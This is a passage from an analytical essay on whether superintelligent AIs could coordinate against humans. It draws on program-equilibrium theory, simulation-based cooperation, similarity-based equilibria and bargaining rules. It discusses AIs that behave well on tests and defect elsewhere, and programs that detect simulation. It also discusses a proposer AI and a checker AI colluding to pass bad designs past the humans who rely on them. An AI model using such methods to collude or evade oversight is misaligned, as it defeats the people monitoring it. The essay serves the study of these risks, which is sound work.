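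Critch's FairBot checks every proof of up to *k* characters. It cooperates if one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When *k* is tiny, it always defects because any such proof would be too long. Critch showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough.

He did this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for every *k*, that if p(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then p(*k*) is true. Then the axioms prove p(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

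The limit doesn't stop FairBot from finding the proof, because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit does. A single proof can cover all large values of *k*, and one can apply it to a particular *k* by writing that number down. In binary, a trillion takes only 40 digits. A FairBot with a limit of a trillion characters therefore needs a proof only slightly longer than a FairBot with a limit of a billion needs, although it can search proofs a thousand times as long.

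Two programs can also cooperate if they have different limits or aren't FairBots. Critch calls a program "fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if it allows itself longer proofs for longer opponents. Any two fair programs cooperate once both limits are high enough.

Critch assumed that the work a formal system needs to check its own proofs doesn't grow too fast. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved a bound on that work for a specific system, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. The bound is looser than the one Critch thought reasonable, but tight enough for the theorem. Like Critch, they show that a threshold for *k* exists but don't calculate it.

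Running time is a more serious problem. Critch and colleagues describe FairBot as trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and they point out that a program that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. A superintelligence would presumably search far more efficiently than that alphabetical method. Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof for Duclaux and colleagues in about two months, so AIs are already good at finding proofs about small programs like these. But a short proof that the opponent will cooperate also has to exist, and for a large neural network there may not be one.

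### Simulating the opponent

A program could also simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if each program always simulates the other, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop with a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

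Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program meets a copy of itself. On each run, the program has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and a 95% chance of starting another simulation. The chain therefore lasts 20 runs on average, counting the first. It has a 0.6% chance of going beyond 100 runs and zero chance of never ending. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate every time and get 3 each.

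Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 5% of the time and gets 0, and defects 95% of the time and gets 1. Its average is 0.95, which is 0.05 less than it would get by always defecting. DefectBot gets 5 when the program cooperates and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.20. Its owner could have got 3 by submitting a cooperative program.

| ε | Average runs in self-play | Program's payoff against DefectBot | DefectBot's payoff |
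|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but takes more computing. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if ε exceeds 1/3. At ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times out of six would average about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. The limit rises to 2/3 if a successful defector gets 4 instead of 5, as in the game Oesterheld analyses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

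Oesterheld also proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other, unlike mismatched CliqueBots. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulating program too, after a small change. The original PrudentBot requires its opponent to always defect against DefectBot, and the simulating program sometimes cooperates. In Oesterheld's version, the opponent only has to defect with high enough probability. CliqueBot still cooperates with none of these programs. Superintelligences could therefore cooperate in this game without having agreed on a standard, which makes item 34 more plausible than CliqueBot alone would.

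Simulation gets harder with more players. If 20 programs each simulated the other 19, one run could start 19 more, each of which could start another 19. With separate random draws, this could go on forever unless ε was about 0.95 or higher, and a program that cooperates outright 95% of the time is easy to exploit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) introduces more flexible programs that simulate each other. It shows that these programs can sustain a wide range of payoffs, much as in Tennenholtz's theorem, if they can all see the same random numbers. It also proves that without shared random numbers, no programs of this kind can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can. So a group of AIs that relied on simulation might need a shared source of randomness that they all trusted.

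### Programs that behave unexpectedly

Reading each other's code can also lead programs to defect. Critch and colleagues studied several programs that look for proofs of up to *k* characters, including Critch's FairBot, which they call DUPOC. With a large enough *k*, each does the following when it meets its own copy:

| Program | Rule | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot (DUPOC) | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
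| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent does too" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks like the friendliest of the four programs and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that both copies will defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem this means that such a proof exists. If *k* is very small, they cooperate, because neither can find the proof. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well could also start to defect as they come to understand each other better. AIs that follow a similar rule might cooperate only until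 they can read each other's code.

Even specialists have trouble predicting these games. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for their formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and they showed that two programs related in this way must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates, which gives FairBot 5 and CUPOD 0.

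They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, which says in the answer to an exercise that DIMCID and a program that always cooperates would both cooperate. DIMCID actually defects against any opponent once *k* is large enough. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. That statement is automatically true when DIMCID does not cooperate, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement and make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect.

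Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot that limits both of its searches to *k* characters, but could not determine whether it cooperates with itself or with FairBot. PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search found nothing, and the shortest proof of that may be longer than anything the search itself examined. How much longer depends on an unsolved problem about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no short contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among the 12 programs they analysed, and the same problem affects the other 9.

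FairBot still cooperates with itself under their results, but the results weaken the idea that smarter agents will simply use a smarter program. FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, even one that would cooperate regardless. PrudentBot defects against such unconditional cooperators, but no one has yet shown that two PrudentBots with the same limit would cooperate with each other.

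### What the theorems leave open

These theorems support the second of the five steps in Yudkowsky's argument, that each AI can verify the other's conditional commitment. They show that self-interested players can in principle cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, without an outside enforcer, if each can read the other's program.

These results don't show that programs will cooperate. If one player submits DefectBot, the other can't get a payoff above 1, so two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the equilibria of a game in which each player chooses from eight programs and may choose at random. Both programs always cooperate in one group of equilibria and always defect in another. There is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise and both programs cooperate 11/18 of the time, or about 61%.

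Yudkowsky calls cooperation among the AIs the "natural and obvious equilibrium", and one simulation lends this some support. Duclaux and colleagues started populations with random mixtures of the eight programs and let the programs with higher payoffs spread. Every population ended up cooperating fully. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% did. But the researchers had put FairBot in the library, and every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game required each player to choose it at least one time in nine. The simulation suggests that FairBot spreads once it is available, but does not show where it would come from.

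People designed FairBot and its relatives to cooperate. Nobody has derived them from the goals of a paperclip maximizer or found them inside a trained AI. A superintelligence that understood the theorems would have a good reason to submit such a program if it expected others to do the same, but the argument in item 34 also has to show that it would expect this. If there were more than two superintelligences, they would also have to agree on how to share the gains.

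In the 2014 paper, Yudkowsky, Barasz and others asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They answered, "In a word, no, not yet." Their main reason was that the model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. A real AI could show another AI a copy of FairBot and then act on different code. To make the commitment count, it would have to prove that the program it shows is the one that controls its actions.

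## Cooperation when the other's code is only partly understood

FairBot fits in a few lines of code, so another program can work out what it will do. A trained neural network is a list of numbers, often billions of them, and reading them doesn't show when the network will keep a bargain. Two such AIs could exchange complete and genuine copies of themselves and still not know whether to trust each other. Yudkowsky allows for this in item 35, where the AIs may reason about "probability distributions over" each other's code. The theorems about FairBot don't cover that case, and the work that does relies on other assumptions.

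### What still works on a neural network

Two AIs can compare their files number by number without understanding any of the numbers, so two copies of one network could cooperate by following CliqueBot's rule, which is to cooperate only with exact copies. The rule wouldn't let a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer cooperate, because their networks would differ.

Simulation doesn't require understanding either. An AI that had a copy of another's network could describe the situation to the copy and see what it does. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that size is one obstacle, because at least one of the two networks would have to take in a network as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play games with this much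 access to each other.

A network may also behave differently when it is simulated. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had to guard against this even with short programs in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Their programs simulate each other several levels deep. A program that could detect its level could cooperate in the simulations and defect in the actual game, so DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the level from it. Hiding this from a superintelligence would be harder, since any detail the simulator got wrong could reveal the simulation.

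FairBot's method works worst, because it needs a short proof about what the whole network will do. An AI that meets an unfamiliar network will therefore usually have to act on how the network will probably behave.

### How sure an agent has to be

Suppose an AI in the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other AI will make the same choice as it does with probability *p*, whichever choice that is. If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3*p*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise, for an average of *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. For example, cooperating averages 2.4 and defecting 1.8 when *p* is 80%, but the averages are 1.8 and 2.6 when *p* is 60%.

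The threshold depends on the payoffs. It would fall to 2/3 if a successful defector got 4 instead of 5, but it stays above one half in any prisoner's dilemma.

This calculation applies only to an agent that takes the match to mean that the other AI's choice depends on its own. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its choice would still defect if it could not influence the other AI.

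Yudkowsky described a rule of this kind in a 2022 exchange with Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology researcher who thought people could prevent AIs from colluding. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could simulate a range of possible partners and cooperate if their expected degree of cooperation passed a threshold. He added that the real procedure would be more complicated.

One complication is that expected cooperation is the wrong quantity. If 90% of the possible partners would cooperate whatever the AI did, it would get 2.7 on average by cooperating and 4.6 by defecting. It needs to know how many of them would respond to its own choice. Suppose that some possible partners are reciprocators, which do whatever the AI does. The share of reciprocators that makes cooperation worthwhile depends on how the rest behave:

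| What the other possible partners do | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| Always defect | More than 1/3 |
| Toss a coin | More than 3/7 |
| Always cooperate | More than 1/2 |
| Do the opposite of what the AI does | More than 5/7 |

An AI may need fewer reciprocators among hostile strangers than among generous ones, because it gains less by defecting against hostile ones. The value *p* = 5/7 also fits the second row, because with 3/7 reciprocators and 4/7 coin-tossers, the chance of a match is 3/7 + (1/2 × 4/7) = 5/7.

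Duclaux and colleagues tested programs that follow a threshold rule. Each program receives a probability for every program that its opponent might be. It works out which of them its original version would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. They then varied how much the programs knew about each other. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

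Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, cooperation required a transparency of only 0.14 if the signals came from behaviour and 0.07 if they came from similarities in code. Programs that required certainty could cooperate only at full transparency.

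These results support Yudkowsky's suggestion that AIs can cooperate without reading each other completely. But all the programs in a given test were equally cautious, which probably makes the jump sharper than it would be in a mixed population. The exact pattern also depends on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Without that assumption, full cooperation can still occur at high transparency, but not at every level above a single cutoff. Each program also had only eight possible opponents to consider, all a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues say the theory needs much more work before it applies to large neural networks.

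### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop FairBot, doubts that early AIs will cooperate by reasoning about code. In disagreement 23 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to the 2022 list, he predicts that early AIs will be messy, so they will be able to judge one another's code, and even their own, only by watching behaviour and using the same kinds of tools and reasoning as people do.

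He doesn't deny that such AIs could cooperate. People often cooperate without reading each other's brains, sometimes even when nothing seems to enforce it. *Translucent Players* (2016) explains cooperation in laboratory games by supposing that people expect others to detect their intentions to some degree, a habit formed in face-to-face dealings. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability 80%, unless the other detects a plan to defect and defects in return. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then better if the chance of detection is above about 56%. If there is no chance of detection, the player should defect. AIs that judged each other by behaviour could reason the same way, but being programs would give them no special advantage.

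One reply is that item 35, as worded, applies only to AIs that can already coordinate through each other's code. Yudkowsky doesn't say that the first dangerous AIs will be able to do this. Christiano writes only about "early cooperation", and elsewhere in his post he accepts that AIs will eventually be far more capable than people. Both could therefore be right, and they disagree about when AIs will gain this ability and how much will happen before then.

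Christiano expected this reply. He complains that Yudkowsky regularly finds considerations that matter in the long run and then asserts, without argument, that they matter in the short run. He adds that nobody can assess the predictions if they always apply to some later stage. This is a fair criticism of item 35, since Yudkowsky doesn't define its threshold.

The timing matters because people might get useful work out of AIs that cannot yet coordinate. Yudkowsky told Drexler he could believe that relatively weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them that could stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. So he can accept Christiano's description of early AIs and still think that rivalry between them will not save anyone. He then needs a separate argument that the early period will be too short or its AIs too weak.

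Messy AIs might also shorten that period themselves. A commenter on Christiano's post thought the first superintelligent systems were unlikely to plan explicitly with an exotic decision theory, but might decide that agents that do so are especially powerful and try to build them. If AIs that cannot understand each other's code can build successors that can, the messiness of the first generation is less reassuring.

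### Cooperating on a single number

AIs might be able to cooperate without reasoning about each other's code if they could tell how alike they were. Oesterheld and colleagues study a game in which each player submits a policy, and each policy sees only one number, a noisy measure of how much it differs from the other. They suggest that a mediator might supply the number, or that the AIs might see that their policies came from the same code base.

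In the simplest example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the measured difference is no greater than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that a successful defector gets 4 instead of 5. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

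Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is then 0.1, so this player defects 20% of the time. The other player also sees the gap and defects 10% of the time. The first player's own defections raise its average payoff by 0.2, but the other player's defections lower it by 0.3, so its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither player can gain by changing its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

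The result depends on the payoffs. If a successful defector gets 5, the same change raises the first player's payoff to 3.08, so this pair of policies is no longer an equilibrium. A different measure of similarity could restore cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure, a single number can support every outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself, even if that number can only be 0 or 1. But somebody has to choose the right measure, and both players have to trust it.

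They also trained small neural networks on a more complex version of the dilemma, in which full mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −5. The two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, with an average payoff of about −2.77.

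So neural networks can cooperate on the basis of similarity without understanding each other, but in these experiments they rarely learned to do so without prior training. If the other player doesn't respond to similarity, the best response is to defect, so neither network gains by changing first. The prior training solved this problem, though the networks unlearned some of their cooperation once they began adapting to each other. A superintelligence might identify the whole equilibrium at once instead of reaching it through small improvements, but it would still need to think that the other AI had done the same.

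### One's own choice as evidence

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, which include the agent itself. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, and learns from both. The agents receive no similarity score and never see each other's code.

When such an agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to the worlds in which it is the kind of agent that cooperates. If many of those worlds contain other agents that reason as it does, it also becomes more confident that they will cooperate. Against an exact copy, this leads to mutual cooperation. If the agent thought it was equally likely to face a copy or a coin-tosser, it would expect the other to make the same choice as it did 75% of the time, and with the payoffs used here it would cooperate. If the chance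 of facing a copy were 40%, it would expect the same choice 70% of the time and would defect.

The agents begin by giving simpler worlds more weight. A world that contains two agents running similar programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the agents expect some similarity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of starting belief always creates a positive link between an agent's own policy and its surroundings. They do not show that the link exceeds any particular threshold, such as 5/7.

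They regard their theory as a form of evidential decision theory that does much of what functional decision theory was meant to do. Their agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can update its beliefs in the ordinary way and never has to consider what would follow if its function gave an output that it does not give. This avoids the unsolved problem of constructing the map *G*, and makes the theory a better fit than functional decision theory for AIs that have only probabilistic knowledge of each other.

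But no computer can run the ideal agents, and they rely on a shared "oracle" to predict each other accurately. This is an idealised device that gives all of them consistent answers about what they will do. Two AIs from different makers would have nothing like it. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that any fixed way of behaving is an agent's best response under some set of beliefs. For instance, an agent may be convinced that trying something else would show that it lives in a bad world, so it never tries anything else and never finds out that it is wrong. Two such agents could be stuck in defection as firmly as in cooperation.

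### The incentive to appear cooperative

If an AI cooperates only when the probability that its partner will reciprocate is above a threshold, every potential partner has a reason to appear likely to reciprocate. Suppose that 20% of possible partners are reciprocators and the rest always defect. In the first row of the table, cooperating requires more than a third to be reciprocators. If every reciprocator passes a test that four in five defectors fail, reciprocators make up 56% of those that pass, which is enough. If all the defectors learn to pass, the share falls back to 20%, and the AI should defect against every partner, including the reciprocators.

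Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player chooses, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. The result holds however much else the players know about each other.

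They give behavioural testing as an example. Tests deter defection only if an AI cannot tell them from real situations, because otherwise it can behave well on every test and defect elsewhere. People who test AIs already have this problem, and early AIs would have it too if Christiano is right that they can judge one another only by behaviour. Later AIs may be better at detecting deception, but their partners may also be better at deceiving, and Yudkowsky gives no reason in item 35 to expect detection to succeed.

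Honest AIs may also have reason to hide their code. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example from the study of war, in which one country demands territory from another without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country refuses the inspection, and the two may fight a war that both would rather have avoided. An AI that showed its code to a rival could likewise reveal how to defeat it, or how little it would accept in a bargain.

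Their solution is conditional disclosure, in which each player submits a program that reveals its private information only to players whose programs will do the same and keep to the agreed plan. They prove that this can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others were trying to punish it. In the example, the second country would open its bases only to a country that had bound itself not to exploit what it saw.

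They also give a version in which the programs simulate one another. Cooper and colleagues note that with two players, this closely resembles Oesterheld's earlier simulating program, except that the players carry out an agreed plan instead of simply cooperating, and punish a player that departs from it. All of this assumes that the information a player discloses is genuine, and that the program it shows is the one that makes its decisions.

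### Proving what a network will do

Cryptography could help with the second assumption by preventing an AI from showing one program and secretly using another to produce an answer. The AI could publish a short fingerprint of its network, which would change if anyone altered the network. It could later supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The other AI could then be sure that the network with that fingerprint had produced a particular answer, without seeing the network.

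Such a proof doesn't show how the network will answer a different question later. For the conditional commitment in item 35, the checker would need to know that the proposer will hand over its share once it has its nanotechnology. Somebody has to establish that the network will do this in that future situation before cryptography can be used to prove it privately to others. The proposer might also use a second AI, or a machine that the first network doesn't control.

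DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the AIs could instead put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code and report only what the commitments imply. If a copy tries to pass on information that the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. Cryptographic methods for computing on private data might serve as the box. This protects secrets during an inspection, but the copies still have to understand what they are inspecting. DiGiovanni and Clifton say it is unclear whether separately trained AIs could understand commitments hidden in each other's networks unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

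The AIs could avoid much of this difficulty by handing the decision to something simpler than themselves. Two companies don't need to understand each other's staff if a bank holds the money and releases it only when both have delivered. Similarly, two opaque AIs could give control of what they are dividing to a short program that both can read. They would then only need to verify that program and confirm that neither AI could take back control.

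This resembles Yudkowsky's simplified catastrophe, in which a new AI divides the universe between proposer and checker. The checker has to predict the new AI rather than the proposer. If the new AI is also a large neural network, the checker still has to work out what a network will do from its weights.

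## Dividing the gains and acting as one agent

Even if two AIs can bind themselves and check each other's commitments perfectly, they still have to agree on who gets what. Yudkowsky expects in item 35 that they would behave as a single agent. A single agent doesn't waste resources fighting itself, so to behave this way the AIs would have to agree on a division without wasting much in the process, and then keep to it.

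### Whether two rivals have anything to gain

Commenters on Drexler's 2022 post about preventing collusion argued at length over whether there would be any gains to divide. One argued that two AIs that want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways are in a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses. This commenter thought they might team up for a while, but each would turn on the other once it was strong enough. TekhneMakre replied that the game isn't zero-sum, and Yudkowsky endorsed the reply.

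A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer each value having the universe at 1 and not having it at 0:

| Outcome | Paperclip AI | Staples AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Staples AI gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

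The totals differ, so this is not a constant-sum game. Changing the units can't make the totals equal, because multiplying the paperclip AI's payoffs by a positive number *a* and the staples AI's by a positive number *b* gives totals of *a*, *b* and 0. In a constant-sum game, no option is worse for both players than another, but here both AIs would rather toss a coin for the universe, which is worth 0.5 to each, than have neither get it.

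The first commenter granted the arithmetic but thought that, in the long run, one side would almost certainly win. If one side is certain to win, the game is constant-sum, and two equally strong AIs gain nothing by tossing a coin instead of fighting. The dispute is therefore about the probability, *d*, that a fight ruins both. Between equals, fighting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *d*) to each AI, and an even split is worth 0.5. If there is a chance *c* that the partner cheats and takes everything, the split is worth only 0.5 × (1 − *c*), which is better than fighting only if *c* is less than *d*. If *d* is 20%, an AI can accept almost a 20% risk of betrayal, but if *d* is 0.1%, almost any doubt about the partner prevents a deal.

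TekhneMakre is right about the situation in item 35, where people might shut down both AIs if they fail to cooperate. Even AIs that face no risk of ruin can gain from a deal, because fighting uses up resources and because an AI may value the first half of the universe it gets more than the second. If half is worth 0.7 to an AI and the whole is worth 1, it should prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything. The zero-sum view fits only AIs that value resources in strict proportion to their quantity and can fight with almost no losses or risk.

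### Two demands for 60%

Suppose the gains from cooperating are worth 10 units, and each AI locks in a demand before seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each AI gets what it asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. If each demands 6 units, the total is 12 and both get nothing, although both would have preferred almost any division.

Both AIs can choose sensibly and still end up with nothing. Suppose each can either demand 6 or settle for 4. Settling gets an AI 4 whatever the other does, while demanding 6 gets it 6 if the other settles and 0 otherwise. Demanding 6 therefore has the higher expected payoff if the other AI is less than one-third likely to do the same. If both AIs put that chance at 20%, each expects 4.8 from demanding 6, so both demand it and get 0. In one equilibrium, each AI demands 6 at random one time in three, but even then both get nothing in one encounter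 out of nine.

Any two demands that add up to exactly 10 are also an equilibrium, whether they are 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, and Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't help the players choose among them.

Players that can read each other's code may still fail to reach any efficient deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two people whose AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. One person gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the other gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and they get nothing if the assistants pick different slots. Each person submits a program that can read the other's. A stubborn program always picks its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program does the same unless it sees that the other program is stubborn, in which case it picks the other owner's favourite.

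A stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one. A flexible program gets 1 against a stubborn one and 0 against another flexible one, so a person should submit the stubborn program if the chance of facing a flexible one is above 25%. If both people think the chance is that high, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting never happens. This can happen even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because each person had to choose a program without knowing what the other would choose.

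An AI could avoid the collision by promising to back down whenever it finds that the other AI has made an incompatible demand. But the other AI could then safely demand more, which is a reason not to make the promise.

### Commitment races

If one AI will settle for 4 once it knows that the other's demand for 6 is irrevocable, each has a reason to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), argues that this could lead AIs to commit disastrously early. He compares the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at once they crash.

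Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat when that is the better option, and threatens others when it expects them to give in. It therefore gains by committing first. "First" depends on what each agent has learned about the other, not on clock time, because an agent can't give in to a commitment it doesn't know about. This rewards agents for committing while they know little, which is when they are most likely to make a mistake.

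Agents that only want to be fair can have the same problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying by different theories of bargaining. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AIs are dividing 10 units, and the first can use all of them but the second can use at most 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each 62.5% of its maximum, which is 6.25 for the first AI and 3.75 for the second. If the first AI insists on 6.25 and the second on 5, their demands add up to 11.25, and each regards the other as the bully. When they meet years later, their resolutions may lock them into a war.

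Kokotajlo didn't predict that this would happen by default, but he thought the stakes were high enough to study it, partly because an AI can make a lasting commitment by altering its own code, which people cannot do. In a later discussion, he wrote that if AIs that took over the world were only as good at bargaining as people are, they would most likely squabble, perhaps fight a little, and eventually form a stable government. That would be a form of cooperation, but it would fall short of acting as a single agent.

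Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, give three more general reasons why highly capable AIs might fight. Two AIs that would both prefer a deal might be unable to credibly reveal what they know or bind themselves to the terms. Even if they can do both, they might lock in incompatible demands. Or an AI might not mind conflict, for instance because it wants its rival to suffer. Greater intelligence should help AIs find ways to reveal information and make commitments. But it wouldn't change an AI's taste for conflict, and it may come too late to undo demands that the AI locked in when it was less capable.

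### Yudkowsky's fairness rule

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents would get caught in such a race, because a sensible agent would respond to an aggressive commitment in a way that makes it unprofitable. The idea goes back to his 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In it, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents can read each other's code, so they can make binding deals.

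Cooperating throughout gives the agents 12 each, and defecting throughout gives them 8 each. Suppose one agent insists on a deal in which it defects once, which would give it 14 and the other 9. In the other agent's place, Yudkowsky would refuse, although 9 is better than 8, because an agent that accepts such deals will be offered nothing better. But he would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other agent 11. Both get less than the 12 that he considers fair, so the other agent gains nothing by having a self-serving idea of fairness. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would from a fair one.

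He later extended the rule with probabilities. Suppose a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units, and both sides get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder thinks 5 is fair, but the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer gets 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average. The responder therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so that the proposer averages slightly less than 5 and would have done better to offer an even split.

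| Offer to the responder | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | Just under 5/6 | Just under 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | Just under 5/7 | Just under 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | Just under 5/8 | Just under 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | Just under 5/9 | Just under 0.56 |

A responder that refused every offer below 5 would also deter greed, but it would get nothing from an agent that honestly thought a lower offer was fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, most of those deals still go through. The rule applies in the same way when the other side has already committed to its demand, so committing early gains nothing against an agent known to follow the rule.

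The rule wastes more when the two sides disagree more about what is fair. If each AI thinks it deserves 6 and offers the other 4, the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4 and accepts with a probability just under 4/6, so about a third of these deals collapse. That is a poor imitation of a single agent, but it might be good enough for an AI that proposes designs and another that checks them. They would still get about two in three bad designs past the people relying on them.

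Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. If one AI thinks 5–5 is fair and the other thinks it deserves 6, the first gets 4 and the second gets 5. Only 1 unit is wasted, compared with an average of about 1.67 under the probability rule. But the second AI gets 5 whatever it claims to deserve, so it could claim 9 and leave the first AI with 1 without losing anything. Yudkowsky's version has a small penalty for greed that prevents this.

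A small penalty may not be enough to deter greedy demands in a mixed population. Suppose some responders always accept 4 and the rest accept it with probability 0.8, so that demanding 6 earns an average of 4.8 from them. Demanding 6 then beats an even split if more than one responder in six always accepts. If the rest always refused, it would take more than five in six. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make greed worthwhile. But steeper penalties also destroy more of the gains when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair.

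The rule also needs a starting standard of fairness, and Yudkowsky assumed one, calling it "magical". Utility functions have no common unit, so the goals of a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer don't determine what an equal split would be. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalizes the idea, also starts with a set of outcomes that each player regards as fair.

Wei Dai, who had been thinking about commitment races since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He could not see how to generalise Yudkowsky's answer into a decision theory, and thought it plausible that very clever agents would try to win the races. Yudkowsky replied that he had described properties a solution should have, and that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. His forecast that superintelligences will reach agreement therefore relies on the expectation that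 they will find a better solution.

### Making disagreement cheaper

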